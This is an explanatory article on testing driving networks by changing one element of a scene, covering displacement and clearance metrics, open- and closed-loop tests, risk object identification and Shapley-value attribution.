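# Testing what driving networks rely on by changing the scene

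## What does it mean to test a driving network by changing the scene?

A driving network is a neural network that turns sensor data, or a description of the surrounding traffic, into a driving plan. The plan is usually a trajectory, a sequence of positions the network proposes for its own vehicle over the next few seconds. Developers mostly grade such networks by how far their trajectories fall from a recorded driver's and how often those trajectories would lead to a collision. Neither measure shows which parts of the scene affected the plan. To find out, researchers change one thing in the scene, run the network again and compare the two plans.

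A car stops at a pedestrian crossing where someone is walking across, the traffic light is red, and the car in front (the lead car) has already stopped. Any one of these would be reason enough to stop, so a network that used only the light would behave exactly like one that used only the pedestrian or only the lead car. Watching the car at this crossing therefore can't show which of them the network uses. Watching it for many more hours helps less than one might expect, because the three tend to occur together in ordinary traffic. A network that receives the car's recent speed as an input may also plan to stop simply because the car is already slowing down.

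Good scores do not show what a network relies on either. Yang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) that a network that never comes near a pedestrian because it always plans short trajectories can score as well as one that yields.

The problem also arises on real roads. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test vehicle of the robotaxi company Motional that repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator thought the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. The vehicle was running CW-Net, an add-on designed to make a planner act through concepts with human-readable names (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*). Its display showed the concept of a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none. In a second case, the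 car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the learned planner was responsible. But the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and the emergency braking stopped the car, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

### The networks under test

Older self-driving systems split the work into separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Camera-to-trajectory networks replace these modules with one trainable model that turns sensor input into driving output. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, trace the approach from early demonstrations such as ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which produced control commands directly, to systems such as UniAD, which keep recognisable stages of perception and prediction inside a single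 network. Some recent designs, such as SparseDrive, represent each detected road user with its own internal vector, called an object token. A tester can therefore intervene on such a network either by changing the camera image or by replacing one of its object tokens with a neutral value.

Other planners don't take images as input. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built one of these, PlanT 2.0, for the driving simulator CARLA. It takes a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a heading, together with the route, the speed limit and a map of the road seen from above. It returns a path for steering and a series of timed positions that set the speed. To remove the pedestrian from the scene, a tester deletes one entry from the list. This ease of editing was one reason for the design, because controlled changes to camera images or laser scans take much more work. Also, when a camera-based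 network fails after such a change, the fault may lie in its perception or in its planning. But the simulator supplies a perfect list, so tests on PlanT 2.0 don't cover the task of finding the pedestrian in an image.

Vision-language-action models, the newest of these designs, build the driving network on a language model. They map images from several cameras and a goal in words to future motion, as *DriveStack-VLA* (2026) describes them, and some also write out a rationale, according to *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the crossing, such a model might produce the sentence "stopping for the pedestrian" along with a trajectory that stops. The sentence is a second output of the same model, and it doesn't guarantee that the pedestrian affected the trajectory. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists aligning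 symbolic reasoning with continuous control as one of the field's unsolved problems. One way to check is to erase the object the model named and see whether the trajectory changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) does this with three models, and picks the object separately for each because two models may name different objects in the same scene.

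### How imitation rewards the wrong cue

Many driving networks learn by imitating an expert driver, which can be a human or a program. Training adjusts the network until its output matches what the expert did in the same recorded situation. The training error measures only this match, so relying on a cue that merely accompanies the expert's action can reduce the error as much as relying on the cue that caused it.

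de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two copies of one network. The first receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error. On the road only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking. Testing on further recordings would not expose the fault, since in those recordings too the light accompanies the braking.

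The dashboard light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues cite measurements with the same pattern. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But when the networks drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38, though with a wide spread). In *ChauffeurNet*, a study from the self-driving company Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) explain how this could happen at a stop sign. The expert's past motion already contains the start of the braking, so the network can learn to stop only when it is already slowing down. When it drives by itself, it never begins to slow, so it never stops. They addressed this by withholding the past motion in half of the training examples.

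### Interventions and reliance

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the input while everything else stays fixed. Write $x$ for the original input and $f(x)$ for the trajectory that the network $f$ plans from it. Let $x'$ be an input that differs from $x$ in one element, for instance because the pedestrian is missing. The scene that $x'$ describes is the counterfactual scene, and the size of the response is the distance between the two plans:

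$$r = \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert$$

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan's reliance on an object, $r$, as the change in the trajectory when the object's token is replaced with a neutral one. If the plan is to stop before the crossing when the pedestrian is present, but to drive on when the pedestrian's token is replaced, then $r$ is large and the plan relied on the pedestrian. The network's parameters stay the same throughout.

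Standard notation distinguishes changing the scene from observing it. $P(A \mid X)$ is the probability of an action $A$ among recorded situations where $X$ held. $P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ is its probability when someone sets $X$ from outside. In the dashboard example, the expert is almost certainly braking whenever the light is on, but switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake. The second probability is hard to obtain for a human driver, since nobody can replay the same second of traffic without the pedestrian, but for a network it takes only one more run with the scene changed.

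The difficulty is making $x'$ differ from $x$ in only one respect. This is easy when the scene is a list of objects, but removing an object from a photograph leaves a hole that has to be filled. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes one object at a time and has an image generator paint in plausible background rather than blurring or blacking out the region, because a black rectangle on the road is itself a new and strange object. The painted background is still an approximation, so part of any response may be due to the painting rather than the object's removal.

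Keeping everything else fixed can also produce scenes that would seldom occur in real traffic. Suppose the lead car stopped because of the pedestrian. In the counterfactual scene, the pedestrian is gone but the lead car is still stopped, for no reason. This is acceptable because the test examines what the network does with its input and does not predict what would have happened in the street.

A test that finds no response to a change in the scene is weaker evidence than one that finds a large response. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) describe a car waiting behind another at a red light. Removing the car in front may change nothing, because the light is still red. If two causes are each enough to produce a response, a tester who removes them one at a time can miss both.

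Removing an object is only one possible edit. Yang and colleagues also darken the image to resemble night, which should not change the correct plan, and Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, start from an empty road and add objects one by one. In all of these tests, the tester chooses the edit and measures the response. Another procedure chooses the response and searches for the smallest edit that produces it. If the car stopped, for example, the tester searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make it go, which might be a green light or a pedestrian standing half a metre further back. Removing each object in turn measures every object's effect, large or small. The search returns only the smallest change by the chosen measure of size, so it can miss an object on which the plan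 relies heavily.

### Three questions about the same object

Researchers mean different things when they call an object "relevant", "important" or "risky". *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) collects several of these usages, which fall into three groups: the object may be one that the network's output depends on, one that made the human driver act, or one that ought to matter because overlooking it could cause an accident.

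Changing the scene shows what a driving network relies on, but not what made a human driver act. The two questions are easy to confuse because studies of human drivers use the same operation. Li and colleagues wanted to know what had made a human driver stop. They trained a model to predict "go" or "stop" from video, removed one road user at a time, and identified as the cause the one whose removal most increased the model's confidence in "go". Their follow-up, *DROID* (2021), also looks for the objects that influence the driver, using only the driver's response as a training signal. Here the model is a tool for studying a person, so it has failed if it picks the wrong road user. When the network itself is under study, the same mismatch is a finding about the network.

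Such mismatches are common. When the driver had stopped for a crossing pedestrian, the best version of Li and colleagues' method located the annotated pedestrian in 35.7% of cases, by the more lenient of their two main criteria. In congestion, where the cause is nearly always the car in front, it located the annotated vehicle in 92.9%. Some of the errors may come from object detection and tracking. Still, we evidently can't safely infer why humans stopped from a model trained on their stops, or infer the network's reasons from theirs.

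The first and third questions can also have different answers. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, with and without a vehicle that stops before an intersection and gives way. Autoware planned the same trajectory in both cases. In another dataset, people labelled the same sort of vehicle as important, presumably because it looks like a possible danger. The identical trajectories don't show whether Autoware should have been more cautious, which is a question about safety.

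For the same reason, a large response is not in itself a fault. Guo and colleagues show a planner that relies about equally on the vehicle ahead and on an object beside the road, so the two values of $r$ are similar. To call the second reliance spurious, they need a standard from outside the network, which they take from physics: whether the object lies in or near the vehicle's path, how soon the two could collide, and what class of object it is. Training data could not supply that standard, because if a certain building appears next to braking cars in every recording, no statistic computed from the recordings will show that the building is harmless.

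### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the network plans from a recorded scene and nobody carries out the plan, so it cannot affect the network's next input. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the vehicle according to the plan and generates the next input from the vehicle's new position.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank networks in opposite orders. Bansal and colleagues compared a version of ChauffeurNet trained by imitation alone with their final version, which also learned from artificially disturbed trajectories and from penalties for collisions and leaving the road. In open loop, on 10,000 recorded examples, the imitation-only version came closer to the expert's trajectory. In closed loop, on 20 variations of a street with a parked car, it hit the parked car about half the time, while the final version hit it 10% of the time.

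They also ran an early form of the intervention test in closed loop, using 20 scenarios with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles. The final network behaved correctly in all of them. Because ChauffeurNet receives a drawn map and not a photograph, leaving out a stop sign left no trace in the input. However, forty scenarios of two simple types are a small sample, and they don't show what the network would do where a stop sign and a stopped car appear together.

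When an intervention is tested in open loop, the two inputs differ in only one element, so that element caused any difference between the plans. But the test captures only a first reaction, and the recorded driver's earlier actions affect the situation it starts from. In most of the Singapore scenes that Yang and colleagues edited, the recorded car was standing still, and a plan to stay put was usually correct with or without the pedestrian. They therefore ran the scenes again with the input speed set to 4 and 8 metres per second. A closed-loop test can follow the consequences of a missed pedestrian as far as a collision. But after the first moment, the two runs differ in more than the pedestrian, because the cars are in different places at different speeds and other road users may have reacted to them.

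Two other common tools, saliency maps and probes, leave the scene unchanged. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that some method scores as important to the output. A probe is a small model trained to estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the lead car, from the network's internal activations. Even if a saliency map highlights a pedestrian at a crossing and a probe recovers the pedestrian's position to within centimetres, the network might have produced the same plan if the crossing had been empty.

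## How is a change in the planned drive measured?

The response $r$ is a distance between two plans of the same network. The open-loop score that developers usually report is instead a distance between one plan and the trajectory of the human driver who recorded the scene.

### Distance from the human driver

On nuScenes, a widely used dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, this score is the L2 error, the straight-line distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over the next three seconds. It can stay the same when the plan changes. Suppose the human driver was 10 metres ahead after three seconds, and the network plans to be 8 metres ahead with a pedestrian in view and 12 metres ahead with the pedestrian removed. Removing the pedestrian moves the planned position by 4 metres, but the error at three seconds is 2 metres in both cases.

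*What Do They See?* compared the two distances for Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human's. Among 360 objects whose removal shifted the plan a lot, the size of the shift was almost uncorrelated with the change in error (0.03). Yang and colleagues found that removing a pedestrian changed the L2 error of six networks by at most 0.07 metres, though these networks' plans responded little to the pedestrian.

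A network can even score well without seeing the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Ego-MLP, a small network that has no cameras and receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command. Its average L2 error on nuScenes was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a camera-based planner that also receives the car's own motion. An earlier camera-free network, AD-MLP, had also used the car's past trajectory, which Li, Yu and colleagues left out because a human driver had produced it. They attribute Ego-MLP's low error largely to the dataset, in which 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead and keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

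They then changed VAD's inputs. Blanking the camera images made its object detection fail completely but raised its L2 error only to 0.46 metres. Setting the input speed to zero raised the error to 6.16 metres. VAD evidently relied much more on the speed than on the images, but some response to a zero speed is correct, since a car standing still should plan a shorter trajectory. The L2 error also understates the harm done by the blank images, which raised the rate of collisions with other road users from 0.33% to 0.54% and the rate at which plans crossed the edge of the road from 2.47% to 3.71%.

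Later attempts to reduce this reliance have had mixed success. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, built a network that forms one plan mainly from the scene and another mainly from the car's own motion, then merges them. Setting the input speed to zero raised this network's error from 0.47 to 4.08 metres, and raised the error of their own version of VAD from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. The new network's increase was smaller in metres, but both errors grew about ninefold. The new network did better when the input speed was an unrealistic 100 metres per second, with an error of 5.06 metres compared with VAD's 14.93.

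The L2 error is a better guide to driving ability on harder, more varied scenes. On the scenes of *DriveE2E* (2025), which are more varied, AD-MLP had the largest L2 error of the networks tested and also drove worst in closed loop. But the L2 error still doesn't measure what a network relies on, because it compares a single plan with a human's.

### Comparing two plans of the same network

Let $p_t$ be the planned position at time step $t$ in the original scene, $p'_t$ the position in the counterfactual scene, and $T$ the number of steps. The average and final displacement are

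$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p'_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FD} = \lVert p'_T - p_T\rVert$$

Some studies call these quantities ADE and FDE, where the E stands for "error". The names come from forecasting, where a predicted trajectory is compared with the recorded one. Here, both trajectories are plans from the same network and neither is the correct answer, so the quantities measure change rather than error.

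Both depend on how far ahead the network plans. If removing the lead car makes the planned speed 1 metre per second higher throughout, the final displacement is 2.5 metres for a 2.5-second plan and 6 metres for a 6-second plan. Yang and colleagues therefore compare their six networks over 2.5 seconds, a horizon they all share. Displacements from studies with different horizons are not directly comparable.

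Displacement also mixes changes of speed with changes of direction. PlanT 2.0 outputs the path and the timed positions separately, which makes the two kinds of change easy to tell apart. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez calculate the planned speed from two successive timed positions and record its absolute change when an object is removed. For the path, they average the distance between corresponding points on the paths planned with and without the object. The points on each path are spaced 1 metre apart along the road at any speed. A slow car ahead on a single-lane road mostly changes the planned speed. On a road with two lanes, the same car may make the planner overtake, which changes the path and may barely change the speed.

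### Did the plan become safer?

Neither displacement nor a change in planned speed reliably measures safety. A displacement of 2 metres may take the car away from a pedestrian or towards one. Braking usually helps, but it may also make a car arrive just as a pedestrian steps out, when it would otherwise have passed well before.

Yang and colleagues measure the clearance instead. If $P_t$ is the pedestrian's recorded position at time $t$, the clearance of a plan is

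$$c_t = \lVert p_t - P_t\rVert - 1.0 - 0.4$$

where 1.0 metre is half the width of the car and 0.4 metres is the radius of a standing adult. They average this over the plan, counting any clearance above 10 metres as 10, so that distant pedestrians don't dominate. They then subtract the average clearance of the plan made without the pedestrian from that of the plan made with the pedestrian in view. A positive difference means that the network kept further away because the pedestrian was there. For the plan made without the pedestrian, they still measure the distance to where the pedestrian really was.

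In 121 cases, the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre. The clearance grew in 43 of these cases, shrank in 42, and changed little in the rest. Measuring displacement alone would have counted all 121 as responses to the pedestrian.

Average clearance can hide one dangerous moment, so Yang and colleagues also use the smallest clearance in their five-part test of how networks treat pedestrians. Neither measure accounts for other road users, so a swerve into oncoming traffic would still increase the clearance to the pedestrian. Both also assume that the pedestrian walks as recorded, whatever the car does.

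### How large a change counts?

Some networks draw trajectories at random, so two runs on the same image give different plans. *What Do They See?* averages the trajectories drawn for each scene and compares the two averages. Picking the best of several trajectories, as forecasting studies often do, could hide a real change. With enough draws, one trajectory will probably land close to the original plan by luck, even if removing the object shifted most of the others. Averaging can also hide a change. If half the trajectories pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, their average runs through the van, and it would stay the same if the network switched to driving straight at the van.

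Results can also vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* compares each edited run with an unedited run of the same scene and seed, and repeats this for three seeds. Matching the seeds removes much of the random difference within a pair, and repeating the test with other seeds shows whether the result depends on the seed. It often does, as in *What Do They See?*, where the ranking of objects by influence changed considerably from seed to seed.

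PlanT 2.0 has a less obvious source of noise. The position of an object in the input list affects the plan, although the order carries no information about the road. Deleting an entry also moves up every entry below it, so a removal can change the plan even if the removed object had no influence. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured this noise by reordering the list without removing anything. They took the 99th percentile of the resulting changes as the noise floor, which was 2.0 metres per second for the planned speed and 1.5 metres for the path. Their relevance score divides each response by its floor and keeps the larger result:

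$$R = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\Delta\text{path}}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

An object counts as relevant if $R$ is greater than 1. This score is later used to check whether the network's attention weights pick out the same objects.

In an invented scene, a car approaches a crossing and its planner sets a planned speed of 3.0 metres per second. A tester removes three objects, one at a time.

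| Object removed | New planned speed (m/s) | Speed change (m/s) | Path change (m) | $R$ | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crossing | 7.4 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 | yes |
| Van parked at the kerb | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | yes |
| Cyclist waiting to cross | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | no |

The cyclist counts as irrelevant, but a difference of 1.4 metres per second puts the car 3.5 metres further on after 2.5 seconds, which could decide whether it hits someone. The floor is high because it has to exceed nearly all the noise in a single comparison. A tester could detect a smaller, consistent effect by averaging the plan over many orderings of the list, with and without the cyclist. The score can also miss an object that changes both speed and path by slightly less than their floors, because it uses only the larger ratio.

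High floors do not rule out false alarms either. If removing an irrelevant object disturbs the plan as much as reordering the list does, the removal has about a 1% chance of exceeding each floor. If these disturbances are independent, a scene with 20 irrelevant objects would have an 18% to 33% chance that at least one counts as relevant. The floors are also specific to PlanT 2.0 and to noise from list order, so they do not measure how much a badly painted background might move the plan of a camera-based network.

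### Scaling by the response to blank cameras

A displacement of half a metre may be large for one network and small for another. To compare networks, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* divides each displacement by the network's average displacement when all its cameras go blank. That average was 2.37 metres for AutoVLA on one dataset and 3.28 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 on another, so a displacement of 0.5 metres would be 21% of the average for AutoVLA and 15% for Alpamayo 1.5.

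The percentage can be misleading because it depends on the response to blank images. A network that hardly uses its cameras, as seemed to be the case for VAD on nuScenes, barely changes its plan when they go blank, and dividing by that small change makes every other response look large. Networks also rarely see blank images in training, so part of the response may occur because the images are unfamiliar. The percentage helps to compare networks, but reports should also give the displacement in metres. Neither number shows whether the change made the plan safer.

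### Measuring the outcome of a drive

In closed loop, testers can record what happens when the car follows its plans. They commonly measure collisions, the minimum time to collision and progress along the route. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Its minimum over a drive distinguishes a near miss from an easy pass, while a collision count treats them the same. Testers include progress to avoid rewarding a car that avoids collisions by hardly moving.

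Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA, calculates a single driving score by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as one that gets halfway without an infraction, so route completion and infractions are more useful as separate measures in an intervention test.

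Small differences between plans can grow during a drive. The simulator carries out only the first part of each plan before the network plans again, so a small difference in that part changes where every later plan begins. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than the planned trajectory. In *NAVSIM* (2024), shortening the simulated drive from 15 to 4 seconds brought the two scores closer together.

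Random differences grow in the same way, so a single pair of drives, one with the pedestrian and one without, cannot show what the pedestrian changed. Both drives should start from the same seed, and the tester should repeat the pair with many seeds. *BEVLM* (2026), for example, reports the mean and spread of its closed-loop results over 50 seeds. Comparing unedited drives with different seeds gives the noise floor.

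The tester also has to state how the other traffic behaves. In BridgeSim, other cars can repeat their recorded motion, follow a formula that adjusts their speed to the vehicle ahead, or deliberately create dangerous situations. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, a car repeating its recorded motion may hit it from behind, whereas a car following the formula would brake too. The choice of rule can also change the intervention itself. Suppose the lead car stopped for a pedestrian in the recording, and the tester removes the pedestrian. A replayed lead car still stops, but a reactive one may drive on, in which case the tested network faces two changes instead of one. *NAVSIM* found that switching from replayed to reactive traffic had little effect on how well open-loop scores matched closed-loop ones, but that result concerns the ranking of planners, not single interventions.

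Closed-loop tests are also slow, taking hours per network in CARLA according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). That paper used published results to look for a faster substitute. Across seven networks, the L2 error did not reliably predict the driving score on Bench2Drive (rank correlation −0.36). Across eight, NAVSIM's score, which rates a single plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, predicted it much better (0.90). Both figures are uncertain because they come from so few networks. NAVSIM's second version is closer to a closed-loop test because it also tests plans from views rendered in advance near the human driver's path, but the network still never receives a view that results from its own plan (*LaWanle*, 2026).

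An open-loop test isolates an object's effect on the plan better than a closed-loop test, but it poorly predicts how much that effect matters on the road. Tang and colleagues gave VAD a false speed in both kinds of test. In the open-loop test on nuScenes, the L2 error was nearly the same whether the input was half the true speed (3.05 metres) or 1.5 times it (3.22 metres), though the planned collision rate was higher for the overestimate. In the closed-loop test on Bench2Drive, the underestimate lowered the driving score only from 44.35 to 41.22, while the overestimate lowered it to 22.78.

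## Which road user caused the stop?

A tester can remove each road user in turn and rank them by how much the output changes. The top-ranked road user is a candidate for what made the car stop. In a 2020 paper, Li and colleagues turned this idea into a task called risk object identification. They define a risk object as one that influences the driver's behaviour, which includes a pedestrian the driver yields to in good time. Earlier work on driving risk mostly looked for road users on a collision course with the car.

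### The removal algorithm

The first step is to train a model that takes about a second of video from the car's front camera and predicts whether the driver goes or stops. "Stop" also covers yielding and steering around something. The model is trained only on these labels, which don't identify the object that mattered. A detector and a tracker find the vehicles and pedestrians. The model computes features for the whole image and for each tracked object, and predicts from both.

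In the second step, the researchers take a clip in which the car stops, remove each tracked object from every frame, one object at a time, and pick the one whose removal gives the highest confidence in "go". If this confidence is 0.1 with everyone present, 0.8 without the pedestrian and 0.2 without the lead car, the method picks the pedestrian. It always picks an object, even if removing that object raises the confidence only from 0.10 to 0.12.

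Each object has to disappear from both the list of tracked objects and the image. Simply blacking out its pixels doesn't work well with an ordinary convolution, which computes each output from a small window of pixels and treats the black ones as part of the scene. Li and colleagues instead used partial convolution, a technique from inpainting. It takes a mask along with the image, ignores the masked pixels and scales up the contribution of the rest. If three of the nine pixels in a window are missing, it multiplies the sum over the other six by 9/6. Features from the surroundings fill the hole layer by layer, and the network never produces a repaired image.

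Partial convolution was not always better than blacking out regions. In a version of the model without separate object features, it located crossing pedestrians with 19.3% accuracy, compared with 13.5% for blacking out. In congestion, blacking out did better, with 82.6% against 77.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that the vehicle that causes a stop in congestion is so close and conspicuous that removing it crudely is enough.

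They also removed random objects from "go" clips during training. These clips keep their label, because a driver who passed an intersection while people walked on the pavement would presumably have done the same with one person fewer. The correct label for a "stop" clip would be uncertain after a removal, because the removed object may have been the only reason for stopping. Training with removals raised the full model's accuracy from 34.4% to 43.0% for crossing vehicles and from 18.9% to 27.0% for crossing pedestrians.

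Holes appear in training only in clips labelled "go", so the model could learn that a hole is itself a sign of "go". Every removed object's score would then overstate how much that object mattered, though the ranking of the objects might stay the same.

### Accuracy on recorded drives

Both the 2020 paper and *DROID* use a 104-hour driving dataset from the Honda Research Institute. The test set has 630 frames in which the driver reacted to a vehicle or a pedestrian, and it excludes stops for red lights and signs. A prediction counts as correct if its box overlaps the annotated box enough, and the accuracies below are averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 50% to 95%.

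*DROID* keeps the removal loop but uses a richer model of the driver. Its clips last almost seven seconds, and the model also uses distances, lane markings, traffic lights and the driver's intended manoeuvre.

| Method | Crossing vehicle (%) | Crossing pedestrian (%) | Parked vehicle (%) | Congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Object with most predicted human gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
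| Attention shortlist, then masking (2020) | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removal (2020) | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |
| Removal (*DROID*) | 32.5 | 12.9 | 28.4 | 57.5 |

*DROID*'s lower scores don't show that the richer model is worse, because the 2020 paper trained a separate model for each of the four situations, while *DROID* trained one for all of them. *DROID* attributes its weak result on pedestrians to the training data, in which the detector found about 17 vehicles for every pedestrian. The strongest competitor in the 2020 paper used attention weights to discard unlikely candidates and then also masked objects one at a time, which probably explains why it came so close.

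The annotations are only a rough guide to why the driver stopped. Annotators knew what type of road user had caused the stop and marked the closest one of that type. A method that favours nearby vehicles therefore has an advantage, even in scenes where the driver was reacting to one further away.

### Later benchmarks and methods

Simulated scenes avoid this problem because a script determines which road user the car has to react to. In *RiskBench*, Kung, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 6,916 such scenes and compared ten methods by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged objects that are true risks with the share of true risks that are flagged. The 2020 removal method scored 33.4%, less than the 53.6% scored by flagging every object within 10 metres.

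Kung and colleagues also gave a planner only the objects that each method had flagged. In scenes where the car had to yield to another road user, the planner collided in 0.4% of cases when given only the true risk, 6.2% with the 10-metre rule and 9.7% with the removal method. The comparison favours the 10-metre rule because flagging a harmless extra car is less dangerous than hiding one the planner must avoid. Even so, the removal method was evidently too unreliable for choosing which objects to give a planner.

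*Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification* (Pao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) removes road users from a map of the scene seen from above, rather than from the camera image. On this map, road users and lane lines repel the car and its destination attracts it. Deleting a road user's repulsion leaves no hole to fill. With the best threshold for each method, the F1 score on RiskBench rose from 41.0% for the 2020 method to 61.3%, and the running time fell by 88%. On real drives from nuScenes, the gain was smaller (from 50.7% to 56.1%), and a larger share of the flagged objects were false alarms. The map also tends to miss small objects such as pedestrians, and removal can't identify an object that isn't on the map.

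*Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (Agarwal, Chen and Dariush, 2026), the most direct successor to *DROID*, still uses partial convolution. It raised average accuracy on the 630 Honda frames from *DROID*'s 32.8% to 40.4%. It also introduced RAID, a dataset of 4,691 clips with a wider range of situations, on which its best model averaged 22.1%, compared with 7.0% for random choice. This model did worse than chance on traffic lights and stop signs, partly because the detector often missed them. *RiskWorld* (2026) instead predicts how each object's position relative to the car will change.

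### Does the model stop for the driver's reasons?

All these removals test a model of the driver, so they explain the driver's stops only to the extent that the model relies on the same cues as the driver. *DROID*'s model predicted "go" or "stop" correctly in 92.6% of test frames, far more often than it located the responsible road user. The strict overlap criterion and imperfect annotations explain part of the gap, but the model may also have predicted some stops from other cues, such as a queue of traffic.

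### When either of two cars is enough

Removing one object at a time can also miss a cause when another cause would have the same effect, as with the lead car at a red light. This problem affects driving networks as much as models of drivers. Lusvarghi and colleagues describe a car that waits to turn left while two cars approach. Removing either approaching car changes nothing, because the turning car still waits for the other, so both seem irrelevant. An effect with more than one sufficient cause is called overdetermined.

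Li and colleagues found a similar case when they removed pedestrians one at a time from a group on a crossing. Each removal produced a high "go" score, although the car should still have stopped for the others. They suspected that partial convolution had also weakened the features of the neighbouring pedestrians. When they painted out each pedestrian and ran the same model without masks, the scores fell, as they should. The results would also fit a model that had learned to associate holes with "go". Under either explanation, the method identified real causes of the stop only because the removal was faulty.

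Benchmarks have rarely covered scenes with several risks. Each RAID clip contains a single risk situation, and in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction*, Fu and Chen (2026) list ten other datasets, including RiskBench, as limited to one risk at a time. Their own dataset has about 1,000 simulated scenes in which several risks occur together or in sequence.

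Lusvarghi and colleagues solve the left-turn problem by adding objects to an empty road one at a time. Each car on its own makes Autoware wait, so both count as relevant. This method suits planners that take object lists as input. For a camera-based network, it would mean erasing all the traffic from the image and putting one car back, which is a much larger edit than removing one car.

Insertion fails when objects matter only in combination. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, who went back to removal in their later study, show two slow cars side by side, blocking both lanes of a road. The car behind them has to slow down, but it could overtake if only the slow car in its own lane were there, and drive on if only the other one were. Neither slow car would therefore give it a reason to slow down if added alone to an empty road. Removal identifies both slow cars, because taking either one out of the full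 scene opens a lane.

### Removing pairs and averaging over groups

A tester can find that the two oncoming cars caused the stop by also removing objects in pairs, since the self-driving car turns left when both are gone. But with three oncoming cars, removing any two would still leave one to cause the stop, so the tester would have to remove objects in groups of three. Among 30 objects there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

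Shapley values, which come from game theory, take account of groups of every size. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ objects in the scene, and let $v(S)$ be the response when only the objects in $S$ are present, for example 1 if the planner stops and 0 if it doesn't. The Shapley value of object $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

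The Shapley value of object $i$ is the average change it makes when objects are added to an empty scene one by one, taken over every possible order. With two objects, object $i$ is added either first, as in the insertion test, or last, when the change equals the effect of removing it from the full scene. Its Shapley value is then the average of the insertion and removal results.

The table applies each test to both examples, counting waiting or slowing down as 1 and no reaction as 0. The computing times are for a scene with 28 additional objects that have no effect. Autoware needs roughly 160 milliseconds per plan, and the runs are done one after another.

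| Test | Each oncoming car | Each slow car | Runs for 30 objects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 0 | 1 | 31 | 5 seconds |
| Add one at a time | 1 | 0 | 31 | 5 seconds |
| Remove singles and pairs | 0 alone, 1 as a pair | 1 | 466 | 75 seconds |
| Shapley value, exact | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.07 billion | 5.4 years |
| Shapley value, 200 random orders | about 1/2 | about 1/2 | up to 5,802 | 15 minutes |

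The exact calculation needs $2^n$ runs, one for every possible group. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a standard shortcut that averages over a random sample of orders. With 200 orders, the estimate for one of the oncoming cars would typically be off by about 0.04.

Shapley values give all four cars some credit, but they don't distinguish the two scenes, because a car gets 1/2 whether one car is enough or both are necessary. Running both single-object tests does distinguish them and takes only 62 runs. If adding a car has an effect and removing it has none, something else in the scene is also enough.

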